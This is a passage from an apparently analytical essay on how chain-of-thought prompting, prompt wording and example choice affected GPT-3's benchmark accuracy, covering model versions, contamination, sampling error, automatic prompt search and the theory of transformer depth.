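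Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) independently developed much the same idea in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They report an average gain over chain-of-thought of around 12% across five sets of math problems and three sets of finance questions, mainly with Codex. In both cases, the score measures the model and the interpreter together. This is the right measure if people will use the model with an interpreter, but it overstates how well the model itself can calculate.

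#### Longer examples

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, changed the problems in the prompt but kept the format. They chose the eight GSM8K training problems with the longest solutions, which averaged nine steps, compared with 3.4 in the original examples. Accuracy for text-davinci-002 rose from 48.1% with the original eight to 55.4%. Eight random problems from the same training set gave 49.7%, so most of the rise seems to come from the length of the solutions and not from using GSM8K's own problems. The total amount of text doesn't explain it either, because in a smaller test 24 three-step examples gave 51%, compared with 58.5% for eight nine-step ones.

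Fu and colleagues also sampled 50 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer among the longer ones. With this method, text-davinci-002 scored 72.6% on GSM8K, compared with the 10.4% Kojima and colleagues had measured in the zero-shot format. The difference of about 62 points is an elicitation gap, which is how far a score under one test method falls short of the score under the best known method. The higher score also required eight long worked solutions in the prompt, but no change to the model's weights.

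Some of the improvement came from changes unrelated to the ideas in the paper's title. Fu and colleagues measured how much each change to the prompt added with greedy decoding on 200 problems set aside for development. The longer examples added 5.5 points, and "Let's think step by step" added 5.0. Changing the label before each question from "Q" to "Question" added another 4.0 points, or eight problems.

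## Which versions of GPT-3 produced the figures, and how reliable are they?

The famous figures come from text-davinci-002. Researchers usually called it GPT-3, but the original 2020 model, davinci, did much worse on the same problems. In an appendix, Kojima and colleagues give MultiArith accuracies for both models and for text-davinci-001, an earlier instruction-tuned model.

| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
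|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.3% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| Few-shot, eight examples | 8.1% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 19.0% | 47.8% | 78.7% |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought, eight examples | 44.3% | 36.8% | 93.0% |

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of davinci, the original GPT-3, from 3.3% to 19.0%, about what text-davinci-002 scored without the phrase. Even with eight worked examples, davinci solved fewer than half of these easy problems. Writing out the steps helped all three versions, but only the newest reached the accuracies the method is known for.

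Outside evidence gives the davinci column some support. In the first version of their paper, Wei and colleagues also tested davinci and found its results comparable to those of the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. With worked examples, LaMDA scored 45.0% on MultiArith, close to davinci's 44.3%, and 14.8% on GSM8K. If the two models were also comparable on GSM8K, the 2020 GPT-3 would have scored roughly 15% on it, about a third of text-davinci-002's score.

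The final version of the same paper lists text-davinci-002 as "GPT-3 175B", which makes it look like the 2020 model. But Kojima and colleagues note that there was no official information about the sizes of the instruction-tuned models, so they guessed the order of sizes from the names. The 2020 model and text-davinci-002 may therefore differ in size as well as in training.

### Dividing the gain between the model and the prompt

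Accuracy rises by 89.7 percentage points from davinci with a zero-shot prompt to text-davinci-002 with worked examples. The share of that gain that comes from the better model depends on whether the model or the prompt changes first.

| Order of the changes | Gain from the model | Gain from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, then prompt | 14.4 points (3.3% to 17.7%) | 75.3 points (17.7% to 93.0%) |
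| Prompt first, then model | 48.7 points (3.3% to 44.3%, then to 93.0%) | 41.0 points (3.3% to 44.3%) |

Someone who attributes 84% of the rise to the prompt and someone who attributes 46% to it can both be right. The two answers differ because the changes help each other. Changing only the model adds 14.4 points and changing only the prompt adds 41.0, which together make 55.4. The remaining 34.3 points appear only when both change:

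89.7 = 14.4 (model alone) + 41.0 (prompt alone) + 34.3 (both together)

Averaging the two orders would attribute about 32 points to the model and about 58 to the prompt, but splitting the joint part in half is only a convention.

The part of the gain that requires changing both the model and the prompt is even larger for the phrase "Let's think step by step". The phrase added 15.7 points to davinci's accuracy and 61.0 to text-davinci-002's. Accuracy was 75.4 points higher for text-davinci-002 with the phrase than for davinci without it, and 45.3 of those points required both changes.

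The phrase raised accuracy by more percentage points for text-davinci-002, but by a larger ratio for davinci, whose accuracy it multiplied by almost six, compared with about four and a half for text-davinci-002. Percentage points seem the better measure for someone who wants to know how many more problems a model will solve. Still, the table doesn't support a general claim that the newer model was more sensitive to the prompt, because the answer depends on which measure is used.

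### What OpenAI changed between the versions

OpenAI published little about how it trained text-davinci-002. Many researchers at first wrongly assumed that it was InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, a second model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

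The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the claim that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with reinforcement learning. Its writer had spent months attributing the model's odd behavior to that method before finding out that OpenAI had not used it. According to a comment on the post, OpenAI then released a description of the actual method, supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given 7 out of 7. Another commenter had asked Jan Leike of OpenAI where those outputs came from, and he replied, "A mix of previously trained models."

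Kojima and colleagues wrote that the InstructGPT paper's account of its data confirmed that the model was "not specially engineered for multi-step reasoning". But that account describes a different training run from the one that produced text-davinci-002. The raters may well have given top marks to worked solutions of math problems, in which case the fine-tuning would have taught text-davinci-002 to write them. There is no public list of the training examples to check.

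The underlying model also changed. Kojima and colleagues understood that the fine-tuning data ran to October 2019 for text-davinci-001 and to June 2021 for text-davinci-002. OpenAI later put text-davinci-002 in a new series called GPT-3.5. OpenAI's index of models, as quoted on a wiki page titled *GPT-3.5*, described the series as trained on "a blend of text and code from before Q4 2021". OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning code-davinci-002, which scored highly in the later prompting studies.

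Two older models can each be compared with an instruction-tuned one, davinci with text-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002. When given worked examples, the instruction-tuned model did worse than the older one in both pairs. On MultiArith, davinci scored 44.3% and text-davinci-001 scored 36.8%, while Wei and colleagues measured 96.2% for code-davinci-002 and 91.7% for text-davinci-002. The difference in the newer pair was much larger on GSM8K, at about 16 points.

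Instruction tuning seems to have helped a lot when the prompt contained no examples. With the phrase alone, davinci scored 19.0% and text-davinci-001 scored 47.8%. Perhaps the tuning taught the model to respond to a bare request but made it somewhat worse at using examples. That would also explain why text-davinci-001 is the only model in the table that did better with the phrase than with eight worked examples.

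Instruction tuning can't explain the high scores with worked examples. Accuracy in that format fell by 7.5 points from davinci to text-davinci-001, then rose by 56.2 points to text-davinci-002. Most of that rise probably comes from the new underlying model.

### Training on code as an explanation

The best-known explanation for the new model's improvement is that it was trained on computer code. This explanation comes from the essay *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, in which Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to trace each ability of the GPT-3.5 models to a stage of training. They inferred these links from published scores and OpenAI's descriptions. *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability*, a summary of the essay, reports their conclusion that complex reasoning is "likely" to come from training on code. They also suggested that code training adds new abilities, while instruction tuning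 only unlocks abilities the model already has.

Training on code may help a model use worked examples. Such examples raised code-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K by 43.4 points, from 19.7% to 63.1%, compared with a gain of 31.3 points for text-davinci-002. A program also resembles a worked solution, since it computes intermediate values, names them and uses them later.

The argument also relies on the older models lacking the ability. BestHub's *Analyzing the Emergent Abilities of ChatGPT and the Technical Roadmap of GPT-3.5*, which repeats the case for code training, cites "the lack of such ability in text-davinci-001". Kojima and colleagues' table contradicts this. Writing out steps raised text-davinci-001's accuracy on MultiArith from 8.0% to 47.8%, and davinci's from 8.1% to 44.3% when the examples included steps. Both models came before the GPT-3.5 series, which was trained on a blend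 of text and code. Code training may have made the steps much more reliable, especially on harder problems, but the table is strong evidence that models could benefit from written steps without that training.

It is also hard to separate the effect of code from that of the other changes. The GPT-3.5 models had more recent data, and according to the essay's summary, code-davinci-002 was very probably not built on the original davinci. Better text, longer training or a different model size could each account for part of the improvement. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) describe the sort of experiment that could separate these causes, though nobody outside OpenAI could run one on GPT-3. They trained models of equal size on data with different proportions of code, keeping the total amount of data fixed in one setup and adding code to a fixed amount of language data in the other.

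Later work on other models suggests that training on code can help, but by less than the jump in the table. *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average improvement of 7.1% across nine math datasets for an 8-billion-parameter model. That model was trained on step-by-step traces of running programs, which resemble worked solutions more than ordinary code does. In *Not All Code Is Equal*, Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies treat code as a single ingredient, so it remains unclear which properties of code improve reasoning. Code training plausibly contributed to text-davinci-002's scores, but the evidence isn't good enough to say how much.

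### Sampling error and single runs

Each accuracy comes from a limited number of problems, and a different set of similar problems would have given a slightly different result. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* problems right, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and about 95% of such samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the long-run accuracy. For the 78.7% on MultiArith's 600 problems, the standard error is √(0.787 × 0.213 / 600), or 1.67 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 3.3 points either way.

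The table applies this to text-davinci-002's scores with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step", using the test sizes in Kojima and colleagues' appendix.

| Test | Problems | Zero-shot | With the phrase | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 600 | 17.7% ± 3.1 | 78.7% ± 3.3 | 61.0 ± 4.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 10.4% ± 1.6 | 40.7% ± 2.7 | 30.3 ± 3.1 |
| AQuA | 254 | 22.4% ± 5.1 | 33.5% ± 5.8 | 11.1 ± 7.7 |
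| SVAMP | 1,000 | 58.8% ± 3.1 | 62.1% ± 3.0 | 3.3 ± 4.3 |

The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K are clearly too large to be explained by chance in the choice of problems. The gain on AQuA is probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points, and the gain on SVAMP could be zero. The margins in the last column treat the two scores as independent. Since both prompts used the same problems, the true margins are probably somewhat smaller, but calculating them requires the results for each problem. However, MultiArith covers only six combinations of operations, so its margin is too narrow for generalizing to all two-step problems.

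The formula also ignores differences between runs on the same problems. Kojima and colleagues ran each experiment once and gave no error bars, explaining that greedy decoding involves no randomness. Greedy decoding should make a result repeatable, but one run doesn't show how much the accuracy depends on the order of the examples. Wei and colleagues measured this for LaMDA across five random orders and found standard deviations of 1.6 points on MultiArith and 0.7 on GSM8K. They didn't do the same for GPT-3 because additional queries were "limited and expensive".

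The few-shot chain-of-thought baselines in the other papers from 2022 offer a rough check on the figures. On GSM8K, three groups' scores for text-davinci-002 are within two points of each other, but those for code-davinci-002 range from 60.1% to 65.6% on the same test problems.

Kojima and colleagues' paper also gives two different accuracies for text-davinci-002 on MultiArith with what looks like the same format of worked examples. The main results give 93.0%, while a later table on the choice of examples gives 88.2%, a difference of about 29 problems. In these studies, it is reasonable to trust differences of 10 points or more on MultiArith and GSM8K, and to doubt differences below about five unless someone has repeated them. The effect of the phrase is well over 10 points.

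### Could the model have memorized the problems?

If a model's training data includes test problems, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory rather than reasoning. The dates suggest that contamination is unlikely for GSM8K and possible for MultiArith.

Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K in October 2021, after the reported training data cutoffs of text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002. Kojima and colleagues give a cutoff of June 2021 for text-davinci-002, and *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), a blog's copy of OpenAI's list of models, gives the same date for both models. OpenAI's index gives a looser limit, before the fourth quarter of 2021, which also falls just before the release.

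However, the release date alone doesn't rule out that OpenAI put the test problems into the fine-tuning data. OpenAI created GSM8K, so it had the problems before anyone else did, and it is unclear whether the June 2021 limit applies to the human demonstrations and rated outputs used for fine-tuning. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did include the test problems.

MultiArith has been public since 2015, so its problems could have been in the training data of all three versions in the first table. Memorized answers should help most in the zero-shot format, where the model has to give a number immediately, but davinci got only 3.3% right in that format and text-davinci-002 got 17.7%. These low scores suggest that neither model had memorized many of the answers.

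A model might instead have memorized worked solutions, which it could reproduce only when a prompt let it write them out. This is harder to exclude, but there are three pieces of evidence against it as the main explanation:

- The phrase multiplied text-davinci-002's accuracy by about four on both tests, although by the stated dates the model could have seen only one of them.
- Kojima and colleagues used the same phrase on a task that they had generated themselves, which was to join the last letters of four randomly chosen names. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 57.6%. The model can't have memorized the answers to 500 random combinations.
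- When Gao and colleagues put large random numbers into GSM8K problems, code-davinci-002 still got 61.2% right by writing programs. Remembered answers would have been wrong for the new numbers, though the model could still have remembered how to set up some of the problems.

Kojima and colleagues similarly argued that the models were unlikely to be "simply memorizing", because the phrase helped several large models and also helped on tasks other than arithmetic. Google's PaLM, for example, rose from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith. Their conclusion seems right for the gains but is less certain for the absolute scores. Contamination could also affect comparisons between versions, because text-davinci-002's training data covered 20 more months in which copies of MultiArith could have spread.

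The best check would be to write new problems of the same difficulty and give them to text-davinci-002. It is too late for that.

### The withdrawal of the models

OpenAI shut down davinci, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on January 4, 2024, after announcing the plan in July 2023. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives both March 23, 2023, and January 4, 2024, as shutdown dates for code-davinci-002.

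The earlier date caused an outcry. OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would end support for Codex that Thursday, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. The newsletter's writers found 96 computer science papers with Codex in their abstracts, which they thought was an undercount. After the criticism, OpenAI said researchers could apply for access for a limited period, which probably explains the second date.

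OpenAI recommended replacing davinci with davinci-002 and the rest with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but these are different models. According to OpenAI's page on *davinci-002*, that model's knowledge extends to September 2021, so it can't be the 2020 GPT-3 renamed. If someone ran the old prompts on davinci-002 and got a different accuracy, they couldn't tell whether the original result was wrong or the change of model caused the difference. OpenAI scheduled both replacements for shutdown on September 28, 2026, and by November no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns.

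In 2022, Wei and colleagues called their GPT-3 results "fully reproducible" even though the models were proprietary. This was true only while OpenAI kept the models available. Outsiders can no longer measure how much text-davinci-002's accuracy varies with the order of the examples, or sample its answers many times to see how often they are right. They also can't try a new prompt on davinci to see whether 44.3% was close to the best it could do.

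Some of the results can still be checked, because Kojima and colleagues published their code and Wei and colleagues included GPT-3's inputs and outputs with their paper. Anyone can use those outputs to mark the answers again or to compare two prompts problem by problem. Kojima and colleagues' code still runs on the openly available models they tested, such as GPT-J and OPT, but those models scored below 4% on MultiArith with or without the phrase "Let's think step by step."

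## How much do the wording and the examples in a prompt matter?

The 78.7% accuracy on MultiArith depended heavily on the exact wording of the prompt. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on that test with text-davinci-002. Nine encourage reasoning, four discourage or misdirect it, and three are unrelated to the problem.

| Phrase at the start of the answer | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | Encouraging | 78.7% |
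| "First," | Encouraging | 77.3% |
| "Let's think about this logically." | Encouraging | 74.5% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | Encouraging | 72.2% |
| "Let's be realistic and think step by step." | Encouraging | 70.8% |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | Encouraging | 70.3% |
| "Let's think" | Encouraging | 57.5% |
| "Before we dive into the answer," | Encouraging | 55.7% |
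| "The answer is after the proof." | Encouraging | 45.7% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | Misleading | 18.8% |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | Misleading | 18.7% |
| "Let's count the number of 'a' in the question." | Misleading | 16.7% |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | Misleading | 9.3% |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | Irrelevant | 17.5% |
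| "Abrakadabra!" | Irrelevant | 15.5% |
| "It's a beautiful day." | Irrelevant | 13.1% |
| No phrase | | 17.7% |

Every encouraging phrase raised accuracy by at least 28 points, so the improvement doesn't require one particular sentence, but the wording affects how large it is. Shortening the phrase to "Let's think" lowered accuracy by 21 points, while the single word "First," did almost as well as the full sentence, probably because text that starts this way usually goes on to a second step.

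The model's answers to one problem suggest that a phrase helps if it gets the model to write out useful steps. In the problem, Megan gets 11 pieces of candy from neighbors and 5 from her sister and eats 8 a day, so the candy lasts 2 days. After "First," the model added up the pieces and worked out that they would last 2 days. After "Let's think", it continued the sentence with "about this in terms of days" and answered 16. After "Don't think. Just feel." it answered 8 straight away.

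Some of the low scores are hard to interpret. When the phrase asked for an incorrect answer, the model reached 3 days, wrote that this was wrong, and gave 4 as the correct answer. It may just have been following the instruction, so the 18.7% accuracy is poor evidence of how well it could reason. After the remark about the restaurant, the model wrote that the candy would last 2.2 days, then gave 2 as its final answer, which was marked correct.

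### Choosing the best of many phrases

Each phrase's measured accuracy is its true accuracy plus some luck with these 600 problems. The highest-scoring phrase probably benefited from good luck, so its score tends to be too high. Suppose nine phrases all had a true accuracy of 75%. The standard error of each score would be about 1.8 points, and the best of the nine would score nearly 78% on average. All the phrases are tested on the same problems, so their errors are partly correlated and the actual bias would be somewhat smaller.

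This bias matters for close comparisons. "Let's think step by step" beat "First," by 1.4 points, or eight problems, and the order could easily reverse on new problems. Luck can't explain the 21-point lead over "Let's think", and the bias is very small compared with the 61-point gain over using no phrase. The usual remedy is to choose a phrase on one set of problems and report its accuracy on another. If Kojima and colleagues picked "Let's think step by step" for its MultiArith score, its 30-point gain on GSM8K is free of this bias.

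### The phrase that asks for the answer

The zero-shot baseline also depends on the closing cue that asks for the answer. Shortening it to "The answer is" made only a small difference on the math tests but a far larger one on two yes-or-no tests, where Kojima and colleagues normally used "The answer (Yes or No) is". These were StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and a coin-flip test, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone.

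| Test | Zero-shot, longer cue | Zero-shot, short cue | Gain from step-by-step phrase, longer cue | Gain from step-by-step phrase, short cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 12.7% | 54.3% | 42.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Coin flip | 12.8% | 53.8% | 78.6 points | 34.0 points |
| Date understanding | 49.3% | 33.6% | 18.2 points | 28.2 points |
| MultiArith | 17.7% | 22.7% | 61.0 points | 56.6 points |
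| GSM8K | 10.4% | 12.5% | 30.3 points | 28.0 points |

Guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no test, so 12.7% can't measure how much the model knew. Most of its replies probably contained no clear yes or no for the program to find. With the longer cue, "Let's think step by step" appears to raise accuracy on StrategyQA by 42 points. When each method gets its better cue, the gain is half a point (54.3% to 54.8%), so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from fixing the format of the answers.

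The short cue also removes more than half of the coin-flip gain, leaving 34 points. The short cue isn't always better, since it lowered accuracy on the date test, where the longer cue names the lettered options. A very low baseline is therefore a reason to read some of the model's replies before concluding that it can't do the task.

### Examples from the wrong task

Worked examples can fail in a similar way. Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 examples with reasoning steps from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and then asked it to solve math problems.

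| Prompt | MultiArith (number) | AQuA (multiple-choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| Commonsense examples with steps | 27.0% | 31.9% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7% | 33.5% |
| Math examples with steps | 88.2% | 39.0% |

The commonsense examples achieved over half of the gain from suitable examples on AQuA, where the answers are also lettered options, but only 13% on MultiArith. Kojima and colleagues concluded that models mostly use examples to infer the format of the answer. This is plausible, but the two tests differ in more than format. The commonsense examples raised accuracy by nearly the same amount on both, 9.3 points on MultiArith and 9.5 on AQuA, and the share is much smaller on MultiArith because suitable examples help much more there. AQuA also has only 254 questions, so its gain is uncertain.

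On both tests, accuracy was lower with unsuitable examples than with the phrase alone. The choice among suitable examples mattered much less. When Kojima and colleagues split the usual eight examples into two groups of four, MultiArith accuracy was 89.2% with one group and 90.5% with the other.

### Who writes the examples

Wei and colleagues measured the effect of writing style more thoroughly, but on Google's LaMDA rather than GPT-3. Three of them, labeled annotators A, B and C, separately wrote out the steps for the same eight problems. Annotator A also wrote a shorter version. For comparison, they took three random sets of eight problems from GSM8K's training set, with solutions written by crowd workers. Each accuracy below is an average over five random orders of the examples.

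| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 43.2% |
| Annotator A | 14.3% | 36.7% | 57.9% |
| Annotator B | 15.5% | 35.2% | 58.2% |
| Annotator C | 17.6% | 37.5% | 60.1% |
| Annotator A, shorter version | 11.1% | 38.7% | 59.6% |
| Three sets from GSM8K | 12.6–12.7% | 32.8–35.6% | 53.9–60.9% |

All of the prompts with steps beat direct answering, so the benefit doesn't depend on one person's style. But the gain on GSM8K ranged from 4.6 to 11.1 points. A researcher who had tried only the shorter version would have reported less than half the improvement from annotator C's examples. No style was best on both tests, since the shorter version did worst on GSM8K and best on SVAMP. Wei and colleagues wrote that the crowd workers' examples beat the baseline by a large margin on every arithmetic test. That claim seems too strong for SVAMP, where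 one of the three sets of examples gained only 3.3 points.

Outside arithmetic, it mattered more who wrote the examples. On a coin-flip task, accuracy was 99.6% with annotator A's examples and 71.4% with annotator C's, although C's had been the best on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues also tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them could not write a prompt that worked, despite their best attempts, but a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly. If the third had not tried, the two failures would have looked like good evidence that the model lacked the ability.

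### The order of the examples and their labels

The best-known result on the order of examples comes from classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) drew ten sets of four labeled reviews and tried every order of each set. Changing only the order could move GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. These figures are for a version with 2.7 billion parameters, not the full 175 billion, but the researchers found that accuracy could also vary a lot in larger models.

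They traced the instability to biases toward certain answers. The model favored labels that were common in the prompt, and especially labels near the end. When the prompt had three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. It also favored words that are common in ordinary text.

To estimate the bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A", which should make both labels equally likely. With one prompt, the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. They rescaled the model's probabilities so that both labels were equally likely for "N/A", which raised average accuracy by up to 30 points across their tasks. In another case, requiring a probability of 68% before counting a review as positive would have given 94% accuracy. The model could tell good reviews from bad ones, but its bias toward one label hid this ability.

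Math problems are probably less vulnerable, since their answers don't come from a short list of labels that the model could favor. The order of the examples made little difference to LaMDA's arithmetic but a large difference on the coin-flip task, where the standard deviation across orders was 11.1 points with annotator C's examples. Wei and colleagues suggested the same cause, a run of examples with the same answer.

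On some tasks, models score almost as well when the labels in the examples are random as when they are correct. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples with random labels on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. This usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels, on average by 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. They tested the original davinci on six of the datasets and found the same pattern.

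Other parts of the examples mattered more. In smaller models that predict the label directly, replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model the kind of text it will be given, the possible labels and the format for pairing them. The model must already have been able to match texts to labels.

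This agrees with the small effect of answer-only examples on GPT-3's math scores, where two examples did as well as eight. But the study included no math word problems, and it doesn't show that mistakes in worked solutions are harmless. In the least-to-most experiments, one example with a missing last step lowered code-davinci-002's accuracy by almost six points. Other researchers have tested examples with deliberately invalid reasoning, and those tests are more relevant to why the steps help.

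### Searching for prompts automatically

Since people can't easily predict which wording will work, researchers began to have language models write and test the prompts. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced a method called Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. It looks for the instruction ρ with the highest average score over questions *Q* with known answers *A*:

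ρ\* = argmax E[*f*(ρ, *Q*, *A*)]

Usually *f* is 1 if the model answers correctly with that instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The search has four steps:

1. A language model reads a few questions with their answers and proposes instructions that might have produced them, 50 by default.
2. A program scores each instruction on a random subset of the training examples.
3. It keeps the best ones and can ask the model for new versions with a similar meaning.
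4. It repeats the scoring on fresh examples until few candidates remain, then returns the one with the highest score on the whole training set.

To improve on "Let's think step by step", the researchers used that sentence to generate solutions with text-davinci-002 and kept those with correct answers. They then searched for a phrase starting with "Let's" that made the model most likely to produce those solutions. The best phrase they found was "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ..." With it, text-davinci-002 scored 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K, gains of 3.3 and 2.3 points over the original sentence.

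These gains, of 20 and 30 problems, are small enough that chance could explain them. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) compared the same two phrases on the next model in the series, text-davinci-003, and found APE's phrase ahead by only 1.0 point on MultiArith and 0.6 on GSM8K. The paper takes this as a sign that the newer model was less sensitive to wording, but part of the original advantage may also have been luck. However, a better search found a prompt that raised text-davinci-003's MultiArith accuracy from 86.0% to 92.3%.

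*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added feedback to the search. Its method, OPRO, shows a language model three sample problems and the 20 best phrases so far with their scores, then asks for a phrase that will score higher. It collects eight new phrases, scores them on about 260 GSM8K training problems, updates the list and repeats for up to 200 rounds. Feedback seems to matter, because when the researchers asked for 50 phrases at once, none beat the one they had started with.

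The table compares GSM8K accuracies for two Google models, PaLM 2-L and text-bison. Only text-bison had instruction tuning.

| Phrase | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 56.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| APE's phrase | 58.8% | 65.6% |
| Best phrase from OPRO | 80.2% | 68.5% |

PaLM 2-L's best phrase was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It also raised accuracy on two tests not used in the search, from 85.7% to 95.3% on MultiArith and from 44.9% to 54.3% on AQuA, so most of the gain is probably real. But the 80.2% is a somewhat high estimate, because Yang and colleagues reported the phrase with the best test accuracy for each pair of models. Accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on the problems used for the search than on the test.

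Small changes in wording could greatly change PaLM 2-L's accuracy. The prompt "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%, although it combines the first prompt with another that scored 71.8%. A person would struggle to predict this from what the prompts mean.

The best phrase also depends on the model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the search on five other models. The resulting phrases scored higher than "Let's think step by step" on Gemini-Pro and the smallest Llama 2, but lower on Mistral 7B and the two larger Llama 2 models. For both the smallest and the largest Llama 2, the search produced "The correlation is present", which has no obvious connection to school math. That phrase scored 5.6 points higher than "Let's think step by step" on the smallest model and 11.4 points lower on the largest.

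### Newer models and scores over many prompts

In the table for PaLM 2-L and text-bison, which model looks better at math depends on the phrase used. PaLM 2-L is 7.4 points ahead with "Let's think step by step" and 6.8 points behind with APE's phrase. Changes of rank like this seem to be common. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a study by Mizrahi and colleagues, who collected 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another study it reviews, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 45 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

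These results are for older models, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how original models' outputs are, compared six wordings of its prompt and found that some ranked the models quite differently. The rank correlation between two wordings, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in four models' choices when a program reworded 262 decision problems. Those rewrites had to keep every fact and the order of the options, so they were a milder change than swapping one instruction for another.

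*When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the GPT-3 experiments. It tested three small reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, on 1,568 multiple-choice questions from school exams. The prompts gave the models roles from kindergartener to university teacher. The models changed their way of speaking, but their accuracy stayed close to the 86% to 92% they scored without a role. Perhaps the role made little difference because these models work through the problem whatever the prompt is, whereas GPT-3 needed a phrase in the prompt to make it do so.

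Explicit instructions could still lower the scores. When Sarapat and colleagues told the models to answer "idk" to anything beyond their role's level, accuracy on those questions fell from 84% to 37% for one model and from 90% to 43% for another, and barely changed for the third. The two models whose scores fell were at least partly following the instruction, so the drop doesn't mean they had become worse at the problems.

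The reason to report scores over many prompts is that a single score depends on both the model's ability and how well the chosen wording happens to work. The average is a better guide to what ordinary users will get, and the spread shows whether a difference between two models is likely to hold with a different prompt. The best score is closer to what the model can do, if the tester chooses the prompt using separate problems. For text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, the nine encouraging phrases averaged 67.0% and ranged from 45.7% to 78.7%.

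## Why does writing out the steps raise accuracy?

Written steps let a language model do more calculations in sequence before it gives an answer. GPT-3 is a transformer, a neural network that runs every token through the same stack of layers, 96 of them in the original model. Each layer can use what the layer below it computed for the current token and all earlier ones, but nothing passes back down the stack. However long the question is, the model has only 96 layers of processing to get from the question to the first token of the answer.

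Writing out the steps gets around this limit because each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer as input. In the baker's problem (6 trays of 8 rolls, minus the 19 sold), a model that answers directly has to compute both 6 × 8 and 48 − 19 in a single pass. If it first writes "6 trays of 8 rolls make 48 rolls", it can read the 48 from its input and only has to subtract. A 20-token solution gives it about 20 × 96 = 1,920 layers in sequence, and the 128 tokens that Kojima and colleagues allowed give it more than 12,000.

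Some researchers want AI companies to disclose how much sequential work their models can do without writing it down. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure based on the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through something a person could read, such as written tokens. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits the length of that path.

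### What the theorems prove

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a version of this account for two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime number, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that every number is a single token. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its width grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length, then at some length it can't evaluate every expression correctly without written steps. If the model copies out the expression after each operation, as in (2 + 3) × 4 = 5 × 4 = 20, five layers of constant width are enough for expressions of any length. With written steps, four layers are enough for equations.

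The negative result assumes that the numbers inside the model have limited precision, which is true of real models, and that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a standard conjecture in complexity theory. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates can solve, and a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC⁰. NC¹ allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, and evaluating expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹.

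The number of steps matters too. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the problems a transformer can solve depend on how much it writes for an input of length *n*.

| Written steps | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
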